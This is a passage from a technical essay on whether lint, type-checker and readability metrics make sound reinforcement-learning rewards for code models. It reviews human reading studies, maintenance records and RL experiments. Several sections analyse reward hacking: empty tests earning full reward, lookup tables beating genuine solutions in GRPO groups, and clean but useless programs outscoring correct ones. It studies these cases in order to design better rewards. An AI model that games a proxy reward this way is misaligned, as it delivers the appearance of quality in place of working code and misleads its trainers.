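A quality term changes which programs this bias affects. When every program in a group passes, the negative advantages go to working programs with low quality scores, and the bias favours the longer ones. A change in code length after training on a quality reward may therefore come from this division rather than from the quality check. A judge that prefers long answers would make the cause even harder to identify. The token count also includes any reasoning the model writes before the program, so a shorter response doesn't necessarily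 contain shorter code.

### Paying for the part that can be measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), an economics paper on incomplete measures of performance, models an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks. The worker chooses how much effort to put into each, and the employer sees only noisy signals of the result. Pay is a fixed amount plus a bonus based on each signal, and the worker maximizes expected pay minus the personal cost of the effort, with an allowance for risk.

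Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly assume that, pay aside, workers care about their total effort and not how they divide it among tasks. Raising the bonus for one task then draws attention away from the others. A factory that pays by the piece may get more output of lower quality, or worn-out machines. Teachers paid by test scores may neglect students' curiosity and writing skills. They show that the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when the employer has good measures of some tasks. The case for rewarding a task gets weaker as the tasks competing with it become harder to measure.

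For code, avoiding lint findings is a measured task and choosing accurate names is an unmeasured one. Leaving out the quality reward and relying on habits the model learned from human code is the equivalent of a fixed wage. A small bonus would be a compromise, but under standard GRPO, giving the bonus a small weight doesn't reduce its effect in a group where every sample passes, because normalizing the rewards cancels the weight.

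Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting easily measured tasks into one job and the others into another. An easy way to apply this is to leave layout and unused imports to other tools instead of rewarding the model for them.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the model to AI. Their agent divides a fixed amount of effort between several dimensions of quality. The reward drives part of its behaviour, and the designer's real goals, as far as the agent has absorbed them, drive the rest. Suppose there are two equally valuable dimensions, few findings and accurate names, and each yields the square root of the effort put into it, so an even split is best. If the reward covers only findings, with a weight of 1, and drives half the agent's behaviour, the effective weights are 1 for findings and 0.5 for names. The agent then puts 80% of its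 effort into reducing findings and 20% into names, and total quality is 1.34, compared with 1.41 for an even split.

Wang and Huang also claim that a measured dimension gets too little effort if its reward weight is below its true value, but this example is a counterexample. Halving the reward for findings changes the effective weights to 0.75 and 0.5, and findings still get 69% of the effort instead of the ideal 50%. With a fixed budget, only the ratio of the weights matters, so lowering the reward reduces the distortion but never reverses it.

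The distortion they call inevitable depends on the dimensions competing for effort. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes how economists distinguish two cases. Tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes the other harder, and complements if it makes the other easier. Code quality has examples of both. Moving the repeated handling fee into a constant removes an unexplained number and makes the programmer name it. But if a model's answer has a length limit, docstrings that only repeat function names leave less room for useful comments.

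A language model may not have a limited amount of effort to divide among tasks, since an accurate name often takes no more tokens than a misleading one. But its probabilities must sum to one, so making some programs more likely makes others less likely. Training to reduce lint findings will initially improve names too if, among the model's own samples, the programs with few findings also tend to have better names.

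### Choosing the best of sixteen

The simplest case of this kind of selection is best-of-n, in which a model writes n programs and a ranking rule keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Suppose proxy scores and true quality are jointly normal, with a correlation of 0.3. The highest of 16 proxy scores is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The expected true quality of that program is the correlation times its proxy score:

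0.3 × 1.77 ≈ 0.53 standard deviations above the mean

A perfect measure would gain 1.77 and a random choice would gain nothing, so even a weak proxy is worth using. But the program it selects is still below average in true quality about 29% of the time.

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target." This doesn't happen in the normal model, where selecting from more programs always raises expected quality. Selection can do harm only if the proxy stops tracking quality among the highest-scoring programs.

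Empty code would break it, because an empty file has no findings. Suppose 1% of the model's programs are empty, beat all the others on the proxy, and have a true quality five standard deviations below the mean of the rest. The expected quality of the selected program, measured from that mean, is then:

| Programs to choose from | No empty programs | 1% empty programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.05 |
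| 4 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 0.53 | −0.29 |
| 64 | 0.70 | −2.00 |

Choosing from four programs still helps, because only 4% of groups that size contain an empty program, compared with 47% of groups of 64. Requiring programs to pass tests would eliminate the empty ones and restore the results in the middle column, but the parcel lookup table would still pass.

The best-known experiment on this pattern, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in 2023, used models that are now several generations old, so it is mainly of historical interest. They optimized a language model against learned reward models and judged the results with a larger reward model that stood in for human preferences. As optimization continued, the larger model's scores for the outputs rose and then fell. This supports Goodhart's law, but also the reply that a trainer can benefit from an imperfect proxy by stopping early. To know when to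 stop, the trainer needs a better measure of quality than the proxy.

Unlike best-of-16, GRPO selects repeatedly and changes the model each time. Suppose that all eight programs in a group pass the tests, and that seven genuine solutions tie on quality while a lookup table scores higher. The lookup table gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight, and each of the others gets −0.38. A trick that appears in 1% of programs appears in about 8% of these groups, and it gets this large advantage each time. Clipping and the drift penalty limit each step, but the trick can still become more common over many steps. A correlation of 0.3 among the original model's programs may therefore not hold among the trained model's programs.

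## Experiments with human readers: do the metrics track readability?

The best-of-n calculation assumed a correlation of 0.3 between a proxy and true quality. Researchers have measured similar correlations by giving people code to read and comparing their ratings, answers or reading times with automatic scores. These correlations range from nearly zero to above 0.5, and much of that spread comes from what the readers had to do and whether the researchers averaged their responses.

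### A readability score learned from ratings

In *Learning a Metric for Code Readability*, Buse and Weimer (2010) had 120 students at the University of Virginia rate the readability of 100 fragments of open-source Java from 1 to 5. Two thirds of the students were in their first or second year. Each fragment contained three simple statements and any surrounding comments, blank lines and headers, with an average length of 7.7 lines. The students were told to use their own judgement of how easy a block of code is to understand. They all rated the same fragments in the same order, for a total of 12,000 ratings.

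Buse and Weimer then trained classifiers to separate the fragments with a mean rating of at least 3.14 from the rest. The inputs were surface features, such as average line length, number of names per line and number of blank lines. The best classifiers were right on 75% to 80% of the fragments held out of training. Line length and names per line were among the strongest predictors. Blank lines mattered more than comments, and name length mattered little.

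None of these features depends on what a name means, so code with misleading names can score as well as code with accurate ones. A language model trained on this score could raise it by inserting blank lines, which lowers the average line length.

### How far readers agree

A typical student's ratings correlated at 0.56 with the group's average, while the classifier's output correlated at 0.63 (0.71 when comparing only rankings). Buse and Weimer concluded that their metric was "just as good" as a human, and that a closer fit wouldn't clearly be better because the metric was already within the readers' margin of error.

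That conclusion needs a qualification. Suppose each rating combines a view of the fragment that all readers share with a personal taste that is independent from reader to reader. A correlation of 0.56 between one reader and the average then implies a correlation of about 0.56², or 0.31, between two readers. Averaging cancels the personal part, so the highest correlation that any automatic score could reach depends on how many readers it has to match:

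| Compared with | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|
| One reader | 0.56 |
| The average of 9 readers | 0.90 |
| The average of 120 readers | 0.99 |

Disagreement between readers therefore greatly limits how well a metric can predict one person's rating, but barely limits how well it can predict the average rating of a large group. Buse and Weimer's classifier scored 0.63, so it had plenty of room to improve.

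The classifier's correlation with a single reader should be about 0.63 × 0.56 = 0.35, slightly above the 0.31 between two readers. If the scores are jointly normal, as in the best-of-n example, the classifier would agree with a given reader about which of two fragments is more readable 61% of the time. Another reader would agree 60% of the time, and someone who knew the group's average exactly would agree 69%.

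The relevant ceiling depends on who will read the code. A company training a model for millions of users presumably wants code that most of them find readable, so the average rating is a sensible target. For a project with three maintainers, their individual ratings may matter more. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* (2025) objects that all existing readability models merge different raters' judgments into one label, neglecting differences between developers.

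Averaging also can't remove a bias that the raters share. If none of the 120 students has learned a certain Java feature, they may all mark it down, and their unfamiliarity will show up in the average as a fault in the code. Shape of Code (2012), a blog post that reanalyses the ratings, points out that wide disagreement is to be expected because students have little experience of source code and readability is a vague term. Agreement seems to increase with experience up to a point. First-year students' ratings correlated with their own group's average at below 0.5, compared with about 0.6 for third- and fourth-year students, but graduate students did not follow the trend.

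### Testing whether readers understood

Readers who rate code can be wrong about whether they have understood it. In *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2019) tested readers' understanding with questions. They selected 50 Java methods, each roughly 30 to 70 lines long, from ten real systems. Each of the 63 participants, 13 of whom were professional developers, received up to eight methods and could look at the surrounding code and search the web. When participants clicked a button to say they had understood a method, the software hid it and showed three questions about what a name in it meant, what a call to another part of the system did, and why the method used an outside library.

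This produced 444 evaluations. *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro, 2026) reused 440 of them and reports that participants said they had understood the method 304 times. They answered all three questions correctly in only 77 of those cases. In 89 (29%), they got at least two wrong, which suggests they had not understood the code.

Scalabrino and colleagues compared these outcomes with 121 metrics. Most measured the code, including cyclomatic complexity, Halstead volume and the features from Buse and Weimer's model, while others measured documentation or the reader's experience. Removing near-duplicates left 73 metrics. Of these, 51 had no correlation stronger than 0.1, positive or negative, with any outcome, and the strongest correlation was about 0.16. Only one metric had a correlation as strong as 0.1 with the time readers took.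 Textual coherence, a measure of how much vocabulary the parts of a method share, had the strongest correlation with correct answers, but in the wrong direction, as readers did slightly worse on more coherent methods.

Combining metrics helped somewhat. In a 2018 reanalysis of an earlier, smaller version of the data, Trockman and colleagues found a small but statistically significant relationship between combined code features and understandability, according to Muñoz Barón and colleagues. Scalabrino and colleagues then built combined models on the full data. A linear regression's predictions correlated at 0.35 with the share of questions answered correctly, though its average error was 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. For time, the best correlation was 0.18. The best classifier was wrong in a third of cases when predicting whether a reader would get at least two answers right.

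Even these figures may be too optimistic for a training reward. The models for five of the six outcomes used the reader's years of Java experience as an input, but a trainer scoring a program doesn't know who will read it. Scalabrino and colleagues also tested their models on one evaluation at a time, leaving other readers' answers about the same method in the training data, whereas a reward has to score programs that nobody has read.

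Correctness varied about as much between readers of the same method (variance 0.13) as between methods for the same reader (0.12). A score computed only from the code is the same for every reader, so it can't account for the variation between readers.

### Cognitive complexity does better on reading time

Muñoz Barón and colleagues' pooled analysis of cognitive complexity looks much more favourable. They collected about 24,000 measurements of 427 snippets from ten data sets, including Buse and Weimer's and Scalabrino and colleagues'. In four of the data sets, readers had worked out what a program would output. In the others, they had answered questions, looked for a bug, filled in missing code or rated what they read. Higher cognitive complexity should go with longer times, fewer correct answers and worse ratings:

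| Outcome | Data sets | Snippets | Pooled correlation | Range across data sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correct answers | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Ease-of-understanding ratings | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Time and errors combined | 6 | 269 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |

They also used brain scans from one study of 16 students and 12 snippets, and found no overall correlation with a measure of concentration.

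Complex code may still have been harder to understand than simple code, despite the weak result for correct answers. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that readers compensated by spending longer on the difficult snippets. A maintainer can do the same, and complexity would then slow the work without necessarily causing mistakes.

Two differences in method explain part of the gap between the 0.54 correlation with time and the almost complete lack of correlation for the 121 metrics. Scalabrino and colleagues compared the metrics with individual evaluations, while Muñoz Barón and colleagues first averaged the readers of each snippet. Averaging alone can raise a correlation substantially, as it did for Buse and Weimer's classifier (0.35 with one reader, 0.63 with the group). Scalabrino and colleagues also used Kendall's coefficient, which usually gives smaller numbers, while Muñoz Barón and colleagues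 converted theirs to Pearson's. On Kendall's scale, 0.54 is about 0.36.

The averaged figure is more relevant to a trainer who cares about readers in general, but it is weak evidence about the code that linters flag. SonarQube, the tool that reports cognitive complexity, flags functions that score above 15 by default. Only two of the ten data sets had any snippets above that level, and the highest score in one of those two was 16.

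Length could also explain the result, since long functions take longer to read. A plain line count might then do nearly as well, which is also van Deursen's objection to the Maintainability Index. In *An empirical study on software understandability and its dependence on code characteristics*, Lavazza, Morasca and Gatto (2023) tested several code measures together. They had students do realistic maintenance tasks on methods from open-source projects, and built models to predict how long the students would take to understand the code. The average error was around 30%, and cognitive complexity did not substantially improve on older measures such as line count and cyclomatic complexity.

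With an error of that size, a typical prediction for a method that takes ten minutes to understand is seven or thirteen minutes. Such predictions would be useful for finding the hardest methods in a large codebase. In reinforcement learning, however, the score is used to compare several solutions to the same task, and the time they take to understand may differ by much less than 30%.

### Predicting which of two snippets is easier

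Comparing two programs could be easier than scoring each one, since errors that affect both equally cancel out. De Silva and colleagues tested this on a total of 150 Java snippets and 12,540 measurements from Buse and Weimer and from Scalabrino and colleagues. They trained ten types of model, from simple classifiers to two large language models, on two versions of the problem. In the absolute version, the model predicts the result for one snippet, such as its rating. In the relative version, the model is given two snippets and predicts which is easier to understand, or whether they are about the same.

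They compared each model with the better of two trivial strategies, guessing at random and always giving the most common answer. The second can be hard to beat. For 48 of Scalabrino and colleagues' 50 methods, the readers' average score was below the maximum, so always predicting this is right 96% of the time. The absolute models often failed to beat the trivial strategies, and their largest average improvement was 33.4%. When predicting the readers' combined verdict, the relative models beat the trivial strategies in 96.8% of the set-ups, by as much as 159.8%. Their results were less consistent when predicting one developer's verdict.

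This is encouraging for GRPO, which uses only how programs compare within a group. But the percentages are improvements over different baselines, so they don't show what share of comparisons a model gets right. The pairs also differ from those in a GRPO group, where every program attempts the same task and the comparison has to depend on how each one is written. De Silva and colleagues paired existing snippets that do different tasks, and one may be easier simply because its task is simpler.

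### Ratings change when readers see a score

The studies with ratings all assume that readers form their own opinion of the code. In *The Mind Is a Powerful Place*, Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when readers are shown a tool's score with the code. They analysed results from 43 software engineering students, who worked out what the same three Java methods would return for various inputs. Next to each method, the students saw an invented difficulty score from 0 to 10, which was always 4 for one group and 8 for the other.

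The students then rated the difficulty of each method on the same scale. Their ratings for the three methods added up to 15.40 on average in the group that saw a score of 4, and 20.83 in the group that saw an 8. That difference of 5.4 points is almost half the 12-point difference between the displayed scores over the three methods. Both groups performed equally well, averaging 0.37 on a measure that combined speed and correctness.

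A company could easily make this mistake when it checks a quality reward. If developers rate a model's code in an editor that displays the complexity score, their ratings will agree with the score partly because they have seen it. The same problem weakens the early evidence for cognitive complexity from SonarSource's 22 projects. Developers fixed most of the code the tool had flagged, but they had seen the flags before they decided that the code needed work.

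### Readability models on AI-written code

Human programmers wrote Buse and Weimer's fragments in 2008 or earlier, but a training reward has to score code written by a language model. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024) tested existing readability models on AI-generated Java code. Interviews with 15 developers identified 12 aspects of code that affect readability, and 390 programmers then assessed these aspects in 120 snippets. The programmers and the models often both rated code highly when it was concise and could run, but the overall correlation between their evaluations was limited.

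The language models that wrote those snippets are long out of date. Newer ones may make the problem worse, because a correlation depends on how much the code varies. Human code includes many very long lines and cramped blocks, which are easy to mark down. If a language model rarely writes such code, surface features are left with the differences they detect least well. If a set of AI-written programs had half the spread in readability scores that Buse and Weimer's fragments had, and the score predicted ratings with the same error as before, its correlation with the average rating would fall from 0.63 to about 0.38.

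GRPO narrows the range further, since every program in a group comes from the same model and answers the same prompt. A correlation measured on fragments from several projects is therefore likely to overstate how well the score can rank programs within a group. A direct test would have people rank the programs from real training groups and compare their rankings with the reward. *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024) names reinforcement learning as one way to bring AI-suggested code closer to developers' expectations, and a reward meant to do that would need this test first.

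### What short snippets and student readers leave out

Buse and Weimer removed context to isolate the effect of layout and other local details, but understanding code often depends on that context. Scalabrino and colleagues give an example of four short lines with clear names that fetch a cookie and attach it to a web request. They expect any readability metric to rate this code as readable. But a developer who doesn't know the library can't tell, without looking elsewhere, whether the call that fetches the cookie might return nothing or throw an error.

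Longer snippets solve only part of this. Scalabrino and colleagues let participants explore the surrounding system, but tested them on one method at a time and didn't ask them to change anything. Lavazza and colleagues set maintenance tasks, but also on individual methods. In a large system, a maintainer also has to find the right method and work out what else a change will affect. Eight copies of one clear function could each score well in tests like these, because participants never have to find all the copies.

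Most of the readers were also students. Six of the ten data sets on cognitive complexity came from students alone. Muñoz Barón and colleagues list a seventh, from Scalabrino and colleagues, under professionals, though only 13 of its 63 participants were professionals. Students reading a stranger's code for the first time resemble new members of a team more than people who have maintained a system for years. Someone who knows a project's conventions may read a dense function quickly and a tidy one that ignores those conventions more slowly.

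A class of students also has more uniform training than most teams. *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability* (Kapitsaki, Lavazza and colleagues, 2025) repeated an earlier experiment with the same code in a different country, using bachelor's instead of master's students. It concluded that code characteristics observably affect understanding only among developers with similar backgrounds. A large project may have newcomers, specialists and the original authors working on the same files, so the correlations from a single class could be higher than a trainer would find among the project's maintainers.

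## Records of maintained software: do metrics and warnings predict maintenance cost?

Studies of real maintenance avoid some of the limits of tests on short snippets, because developers have to find the right code before they can change it. Researchers usually compute metrics on a codebase at one date, then check whether the files with worse scores needed more maintenance afterwards, measured in hours of work, faults or edits. Few projects record the hours spent on each file, so most researchers count edits, either as revisions or as churn (the number of lines added, deleted or modified).

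Churn is itself a proxy for maintenance effort. In *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort*, Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues measured both churn and hours, and found a correlation of 0.59 in the files that developers modified. They cite an earlier analysis of 98 bug fixes in a C system, where the correlation was only 0.36.

### The same system built four times

A file can take a long time to maintain because its code is bad or because what it does is hard. Sjøberg and colleagues had an unusual chance to separate these causes because four contractors had each built the same web-based information system from one specification, mainly in Java, at prices from €18,000 to €61,000. After two years of use, all four systems needed adapting to changes in the underlying platform. The researchers hired six professional developers to adapt them and add a reporting feature that users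 had requested. Each developer did the same three tasks on one system and then on another, while a plug-in in the code editor recorded how long they spent on each file.

The question was whether 12 code smells, patterns that programmers take as signs of bad design, made files more expensive to maintain. One of them is Feature Envy, in which a function uses another class's data more than its own (a class bundles data with the functions that work on it). Sjøberg and colleagues fitted several regression models to the time spent per file. Every model included the developer, the system, and whether it was the developer's first or second round:

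| Also in the model | Variation in effort explained (adjusted R²) |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 15% |
| 12 smells | 36% |
| File size | 38% |
| 12 smells, file size | 42% |
| File size, number of revisions | 58% |
| 12 smells, file size, number of revisions | 58% |

File size alone predicted maintenance effort better than all 12 smells together. The coefficient for Feature Envy fell from 0.72 to 0.37 when the model included file size, and to 0.02 when it also included revisions. In the full model, no smell was associated with significantly more effort. Refused Bequest, in which a class inherits features it doesn't use, was associated with less effort (p = 0.009), but 12 independent tests would produce at least one result that strong by chance about one time in ten.

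Sjøberg and colleagues control for revisions as a sign of how well the developer did the work, but a badly designed file may also take more attempts to change. Those extra revisions would then be part of the smell's effect, and controlling for them would hide that part. The model with smells and file size is a fairer test, and in that model the smells add four percentage points.

The study also covers only the first major changes to these systems, and Sjøberg and colleagues accept that smells may increase effort more after several rounds of maintenance. Experience clearly mattered, since developers' effort fell by about 40% from their first round to their second.

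*Questioning software maintenance metrics* (Sjøberg, Anda and Mockus, 2012) compared the Maintainability Index and other measures of whole systems with the same developers' effort. The metrics gave inconsistent results. Only system size and low cohesion, meaning that the parts of a class have little to do with each other, were strongly associated with more effort. However, the sample was only four systems, so a useless metric would have a 1 in 24 chance of ranking them in exactly the right order.

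Metrics that average over files can favour a system that takes longer to maintain. System C had 10,440 lines and System D had 11,303, but C's files averaged 180 lines and D's averaged 89. The length term of the Maintainability Index therefore gives D's typical file an advantage of about 11 points. Yet maintenance took 28 hours on D and 17 on C, after an adjustment for practice. Differences between developers may explain some of that gap, because one developer could take almost twice as long as another on the same system in the same round. Yamashita and Counsell also evaluated the four systems and found expert judgement more versatile than code smells or a standard set of object-oriented metrics.

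The evidence on duplication, the main fault in the nested parcel function, is also mixed. In a 2005 study of two Java projects by Kim and colleagues, as summarized by Sjøberg and colleagues, 36% of the duplicated code needed consistent changes. In a 2009 study by Jürgens and colleagues, duplicated Java and C# code that developers had changed inconsistently contained more faults than average. Some copies are dangerous, but a rule that penalizes every copy will often penalize harmless ones.

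### Longer code has more of everything

Suppose every line in a codebase has a 1% chance of containing a fault, whatever the line does, and one line in five is a decision. A 20-line function then has a cyclomatic complexity of 5 and an expected 0.2 faults, while a 200-line function has a complexity of 41 and an expected 2 faults. Complexity predicts faults very well here, but only because both grow with length, so simplifying a function without shortening it would not prevent any faults.

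Dividing complexity by length doesn't solve this. The short function now looks worse, with 0.25 points per line against 0.205 for the long one. This is because every function starts with one point before any decisions, and that point adds more to the ratio when there are fewer lines. It is better to compare functions of similar length, or to include length in a regression as Sjøberg and colleagues did.

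Khaled El Emam and colleagues showed this problem in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-Oriented Metrics* (2001). They studied a large telecommunications framework in C++ and recorded which classes contained faults that had caused failures in the field. The metrics that earlier studies had validated were also associated with faults in this framework, but none of them was after the researchers controlled for class size. Researchers who have since studied the histories of open-source projects disagree about how much metrics add beyond size.

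Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, ran a similar check on far more code. They collected 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C from GitHub, and had three AI assistants write each function again from its docstring. They then counted the findings that static analyzers reported for each version. In the human-written Java, line count alone correlated with the number of findings at 0.55. The other metrics did almost as well until the researchers controlled for line count:

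| Metric | Correlation with findings | After controlling for line count |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | about 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Maximum nesting depth | about 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Halstead volume | about 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Maintainability Index | −0.51 | −0.01 |

Even the remaining 0.13 for cyclomatic complexity may be partly circular, because the most common finding in the human-written Java came from a rule against high cyclomatic complexity.

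Findings are also a weak proxy for maintenance cost. About 47% of the findings in human-written Python came from one Pylint rule, which flags code that uses parts of a class that its author marked as internal. Improta and colleagues note that programmers often do this on purpose. The human code had more findings than DeepSeek-Coder's (429,000 against 320,000), but excluding this rule lowers the human total to about 227,000 and leaves the human code with fewer findings than DeepSeek-Coder's.

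The AI-written functions had roughly half the lines and half the cyclomatic complexity of the human ones. They also had a better Maintainability Index, which Improta and colleagues attribute to the functions being shorter, not better engineered.

Short code may still be worth rewarding. The smallest of Sjøberg's four systems took the least effort to maintain, and all four did the same job, as do the programs in a GRPO group. But if a complexity metric works only because it tracks length, a trainer could reward short code directly and would at least know what the model was learning to do.

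### Acting on warnings, and the faults that follow

Linter findings need a different test from metrics, because each finding is a specific claim that something should change. One test is whether developers act on them. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Caitlin Sadowski and colleagues, 2018) describes a week in 2009 that Google set aside for engineers to go through warnings from FindBugs, an analyzer for Java. The engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 44% of them, but fixed only 16%.

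Google later showed warnings during compilation and code review, while developers were still working on the code. It also began counting a warning as a false positive if developers saw it and didn't act on it, even if the warning was technically right. Checks shown in code review must keep their false-positive rate below 10%. Google's developers therefore act on most of their warnings partly because Google has removed the checks they ignored. A trainer could use the same filter to choose lint rules for a reward. This would remove rules that developers consider pointless, but it wouldn't show that following the remaining rules makes code easier to maintain.

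Another approach is to check whether warnings precede faults. Valentina Lenarduzzi and colleagues did this for 21 mature open-source Java projects in *Are SonarQube Rules Inducing Bugs?* (2020). They traced the lines changed by each bug fix back to the commit that had introduced them, then trained machine learning models to predict such commits from the rules the code violated. Only 25 of SonarQube's 202 Java rules had any noticeable association with faults, and even that association was fairly weak. The rules that SonarQube labelled as bugs were generally not predictive.

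In a second study of 33 Apache projects, the same group found no difference in faults between classes with findings and classes without. Classes with findings changed only slightly more often.

These results matter less for readability rules than for rules about bugs, because fault databases don't record the time people spend reading code. A missing docstring, for example, isn't expected to crash a program, but it may slow the next reader by ten minutes.

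### The case for Code Health

The strongest positive results come from CodeScene, a company that sells a code analysis tool. Its Code Health score runs from 1 to 10 and combines many design problems, such as overlong functions, deep nesting and duplication. Adam Tornhill, the company's founder, and Markus Borg tested the score in *Code Red* (2022) on 30,737 files from 39 commercial codebases. Low-scoring files had 15 times as many defects as high-scoring files. Issues in low-scoring files took 124% longer to resolve on average, and the longest cases took nine times as long.

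CodeScene has a commercial interest in these numbers, but they are more relevant to maintenance cost than most because they come from professional teams' issue trackers and include time as well as defects. The main difficulty is file size, since a long file has more room for defects and some of the problems that lower its Code Health are themselves forms of length. If the low-scoring files were five times as long as the others, for example, the 15-fold difference in defects would shrink to threefold per line. The times are also elapsed times from project records, so they can include days when nobody was working on the issue.

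A score averaged over the code can also miss growth in the codebase. *Echoes of AI* (2025) had developers extend a program with or without AI assistants and measured Code Health as one of the outcomes. One developer with an assistant added 10,788 lines, while nobody without one added more than 660. The two developers who added the most code with AI also got the highest Code Health scores. Each part of their code may well be easy to read, but there are thousands more lines to maintain.

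### Does correct code tend to be better code?

A quality reward would be less necessary if models that passed more tests also wrote better-structured code. In *Benchmarking the Titans*, Ghalandarian, Bazargani and Taromirad (2026) looked for this link by giving four models, all now several generations old, 85 short C# tasks each. The share of tests passed had a correlation of 0.075 with a composite quality score (n = 340), and the researchers concluded that correctness and structural quality are independent.

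That conclusion is too strong for the data. Only 16 of the 340 solutions failed any test, so there was very little variation in correctness to compare with quality. The quality score also includes correctness as one of its five parts. GPT-4's failed solutions scored 17 points lower than its successful ones, which Ghalandarian and colleagues describe as a collapse in quality. But those solutions passed about half their tests on average, so roughly 10 of the 17 points would come from the correctness part of the score.

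Some later evidence suggests a modest link between passing tests and static measures of maintainability. In *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026), solutions that passed their tests had a higher Maintainability Index and fewer SonarQube maintainability issues than those that failed, even though they were longer on average. Pass rates may still be an unreliable guide for a trainer. *PreMaQ* (2026) compared four models on 2,695 tasks and found that neither size nor correctness identified which wrote the most maintainable code, as measured by static indicators.

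The C# study also found that when two models solved the same task, the complexities of their solutions correlated at 0.63 to 0.69. Much of a function's complexity therefore comes from the task. A metric that predicts maintenance cost across a codebase may do so by identifying the harder tasks, which doesn't help a trainer rank the programs in a GRPO group, because they all attempt the same task.

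### From human-written code to a training target

Programmers often write simple functions because they have understood a problem and divided it up well, and the same understanding makes their code easy to change. A complexity metric can therefore predict maintenance cost even if complexity doesn't cause it. A model trained on the metric may learn to get low scores in other ways, such as splitting the parcel function at an arbitrary point. Few programmers have a reason to write code like that, so it hardly affects a correlation measured on human-written code.

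The relationship can depend on who or what wrote the code, even before anyone trains on the metric. In the Python that DeepSeek-Coder wrote for Improta and colleagues, a better Maintainability Index was correlated with more warnings about functions and class design (0.49 after controlling for line count). They attribute this to the model's habit of adding simple classes and other structures that the program didn't need. These structures have low complexity but trigger design rules, so rewarding the index would encourage that habit.

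Maintenance records can still rule out bad candidate metrics. If adding a metric to a line count doesn't improve predictions of maintenance cost for human-written code, there is little reason to expect the metric to do better as a reward. A metric that passes this test still needs to be tested on code from the trained model, against an outcome that wasn't part of the reward. Kadam found cases in the literature where fixes passed the analyzer's checks but didn't satisfy human reviewers. In *MaintainCoder* (2025), two code-generation systems scored high on the Maintainability Index, but their programs passed fewer tests after the requirements changed.

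## Reinforcement learning experiments with static-analysis rewards

A few research groups have trained language models with a linter or type checker in the reward. This is still a small part of the field. *RLPF* (2026), which adds running speed to the reward, describes reinforcement learning for code as largely "correctness-centric". The linter and type-checker experiments show that models can learn to satisfy an analyzer. They give much less evidence on whether people find the resulting code easier to read or change, because most of the researchers measured only test results, analyzer results, or both.

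### Rewarding the form of unit tests

An early experiment, first released in 2023, rewarded the quality of tests instead of programs. Steenhoek, Tufano and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation*, had Codex, an old OpenAI model, write unit tests for C# methods. Their method, RLSQM, analyzes each test without running it. It checks, for example, whether the test contains an assertion (a line that compares a result with the expected one), whether it calls the method it is meant to test, and whether it avoids if-statements and error handling, which make tests harder to maintain. A test with a syntax error gets −1. Any other test gets 1 if it has the property the trainer chose to reward, and 0 if it doesn't.

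Steenhoek and colleagues trained a reward model to predict these scores and used its predictions as the PPO reward. Before training, 69% of Codex's tests contained an assertion and 63% called the right method. After the best run, which rewarded calling the method and avoiding conditional logic, those figures rose to 96.5% and 90.8%. They did not run the tests, leaving that to later work. A test that calls the method, ignores the result and then asserts that 1 equals 1 would pass all of these checks.

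Training was unstable when the researchers started from the original Codex, which began to write empty tests or repeat the same assertion or comment. An empty test has correct syntax and no conditional logic, so it gets the full reward of 1 when the trainer is rewarding the absence of conditional logic. They avoided the problem by first fine-tuning Codex on good tests and by keeping the version that did best across all the properties on projects outside the training data. Even then, the trained models wrote fewer comments and descriptive names than the original, which the researchers suspect was a side effect of the fine-tuning.

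Rewarding calls to the method under test produced more assertions than rewarding assertions did. In the data, 34% of those calls were inside an assertion, so the reward model may have learned to score the two together. This correlation happened to help, but a trainer can't count on that.

### A type checker as half of the reward

Yao, Wang and colleagues applied the idea to ordinary programs in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025). Their method, REAL, uses PPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They built APPS+ for maintainability, a set of algorithmic Python problems with 2,038 training tasks and 519 evaluation tasks.

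The quality score q is 1 if the type checker Mypy reports nothing and 0 if it reports anything at all. The correctness score f is the share of tests that the program passes. The reward is

r = α × q + (1 − α) × f

and a program that doesn't run gets −1. They describe the two signals as averaged, which means α = 0.5:

| Program | q | f | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| No findings, passes every test | 1 | 1 | 1 |
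| No findings, passes half the tests | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| No findings, passes no tests | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One finding, passes every test | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ten findings, passes every test | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| One finding, passes no tests | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A clean program that does nothing useful gets the same reward as a correct program that lacks one type annotation. A clean program that fails half its tests gets a higher reward than either. The penalty of −1 doesn't rule out useless code, because an empty Python file runs without an error.

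The two scores also rise at different rates as a program improves. If a program has one finding and fails one of ten tests, fixing the finding adds 0.5 and passing the test adds 0.05. But if it has ten findings, fixing nine adds nothing. PPO doesn't normalize rewards within a group of answers to the same task, so the cancellation described for GRPO doesn't occur, and a smaller α would have weakened the incentive to write clean code.

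Mypy also checks only a small part of maintainability. Declaring the types of `w`, `s` and the return value should be enough to give the nested parcel function q = 1, even though the handling fee is still written out four times.

### Training on each half separately

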